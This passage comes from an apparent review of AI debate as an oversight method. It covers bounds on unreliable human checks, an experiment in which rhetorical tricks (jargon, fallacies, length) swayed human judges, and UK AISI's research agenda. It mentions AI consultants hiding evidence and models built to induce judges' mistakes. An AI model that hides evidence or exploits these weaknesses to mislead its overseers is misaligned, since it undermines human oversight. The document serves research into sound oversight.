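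This works only if Cliff can foresee, before the debate begins, which of the judge's answers will need correcting. Irving had not found a way around this requirement. He reached the proposal through theory and cites no experiment as the reason for it, although cross-examination itself was a response to failures in OpenAI's debates between people.

### Checks that people may carry out wrongly

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc study a person who questions a single AI system, with no opponent. This is closer to consultancy than to debate, but they describe in numbers a person who checks narrow claims and sometimes makes mistakes, and debate also relies on such a person.

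In one example, a language model outputs the claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser lists every condition the schedule must meet, such as no speaker having two sessions at once, and checks randomly chosen conditions against fixed records. If at least one of the J conditions is violated, each correct check has at least a 1/J chance of finding a violation, regardless of the model's output.

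Two numbers describe each check. The first, q, is the greatest chance that a false claim passes a check carried out correctly. The second, c, is the smallest chance that the person does carry it out correctly. In the worst case, every botched check passes, so the chance that a false claim passes is at most

1 − c(1 − q).

The person keeps a running score that starts at 1. Each passed check divides the score by this number, and a single failed check rejects the claim. The person accepts the claim only when the score reaches 20, which keeps the chance of ever accepting a false claim below 5%. Zhang and colleagues prove that the 5% limit holds even if the model adapts its answers during the review.

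The table shows this calculation for a check that, when done correctly, exposes a false claim half the time. The last column assumes that the model always answers adequately and that the person has time for every check.

| Person carries out each check correctly at least | False claim passes a check at most | Passes needed | True claim accepted at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% of the time | 50.5% | 5 | 95% |
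| 90% of the time | 55% | 6 | 53% |
| 80% of the time | 60% | 6 | 26% |

The extra checks protect the person from accepting false claims, but they also give a true claim more chances to fail. The theory therefore guarantees little about true claims unless people carry out each check almost perfectly. Actual results could be better than the last column shows, because a check done incorrectly may still pass a true claim.

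Smaller checks can help if they are much easier. In an example from Zhang and colleagues about multiplying matrices (tables of numbers), five small random checks met both error targets, while redoing the whole multiplication with the same total effort did not. The researchers assumed how hard each task would be for a person and did not measure it.

Their model handles systematic error only in a limited way. c has to hold after every possible conversation and for whatever answer the AI has just given. If some wording made people misread a schedule entry 40% of the time, c could be at most 60% for that check, however careful people were on average. Measuring c properly would therefore require an AI system that tries to cause mistakes.

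Zhang and colleagues derived their bounds from theory, but they cite Ought's 2020 study to show that people check unreliably, and New York University's consultancy experiments to show that some advisers hide evidence.

### Have experiments measured these quantities?

Nobody has published a measurement of ε for human judges facing questions from debaters trained to win. Most experiments report how often judges pick the right side of a whole debate. That figure mixes the judge's errors on narrow claims with the debaters' failures to present evidence.

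Ought's 2020 study of single steps came closer to measuring c, but no debater had trained to find the steps that people get wrong. Zhang and colleagues did not measure c either, because all their simulations used a second language model in place of the person.

Knowing the right answers is harder than collecting enough judgments. If people answered 300 narrow questions without an error, researchers could be about 95% confident that the error rate on that kind of question was below 1%. But Dai asked how anyone could verify ε by experiment when many of the important questions have no answer key.

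Irving's first suggestion was to compare judges with larger, more expert teams that have more time. This would reveal mistakes that careful people avoid, but not mistaken beliefs that the experts share. For example, people who want AI safety research to succeed might all be too optimistic about a new safety method.

Irving's other suggestion was to raise the error allowance, ε, until the protocol stops making useful progress, then lower it slightly. He called this option "not amazing". It finds the largest ε at which the protocol still makes useful progress, but judges' actual error rate may be higher.

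#### Testing judges with rhetorical tricks

Liu and colleagues tested directly whether systematic errors can move human verdicts. They wrote that their study builds on Irving and Askell's call to test human judgment. Language models argued over which of two suspects was guilty in a detective story, and 369 people who had not read the story each judged one debate. The researchers rewrote one side's arguments to be longer, use jargon, contain logical fallacies or rely on information introduced early. The rewritten side sometimes accused the real culprit and sometimes an innocent person.

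The tricks moved verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). This is half the effect of switching the tricks from one side to the other, which was about 17 points. Estimates for the four tricks ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was significant on its own.

The opponent had no chance to expose the trick, because the researchers rewrote one side's speeches but left the opponent's replies to the original version unchanged. They also kept only rewritten debates that had moved at least one of six model judges towards the trick and none away from it. The 8.6 points therefore show that people are susceptible to such tricks, but may overstate how well the tricks would work against an opponent who could point them out.

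People who correctly identified the side using a trick chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Exposing a trick might therefore protect the judge, although people who were already sceptical of a side may have been quicker to notice its tricks.

Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to speaking order, but the order was fixed within each of the four stories. The comparison is therefore between two pairs of stories, and one pair may have been harder.

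#### AISI's questions for psychologists

UK AISI's 2025 research agenda, *Cognitive Science*, draws more directly on human experiments than the theoretical papers do. It treats systematic human error as a problem of designing a process that gets good answers from imperfect people. It credits Irving and Askell's 2019 paper for many of its questions, which include whether to give more weight to confident judges, whether discussion helps, and whether people know how long to think about each question.

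The agenda also proposes trials of complete protocols. One would test whether cross-examination helps human judges, a benefit that OpenAI's team had reported but later experiments never tested. Another would run prover-estimator debate with people. A third would make small changes to a debate's inputs to see whether the outcome changes greatly, which could test the stability that Brown-Cohen and colleagues require. AISI knew of no earlier work on this with human participants.

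Another concern is that people who audit AI systems may stop paying attention before a rare failure occurs, because almost everything they see will be fine. This matters for debates judged by language models, where people would mainly audit the verdicts.

*AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues including Irving, broadens the argument from debate to AI training in general. It calls the psychology of the human judgments used in training "strikingly under-examined" and names five bottlenecks: biased judgment, conflicting values, limited attention, difficulty imagining what would have happened otherwise, and too little expertise to check the work.

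In 2025 Irving invited academics and non-profit organisations to apply to UK AISI for grants of up to £200,000 for this research. UK AISI's agenda describes experiments the institute would like to see but names no funded study of human debate judges already under way.
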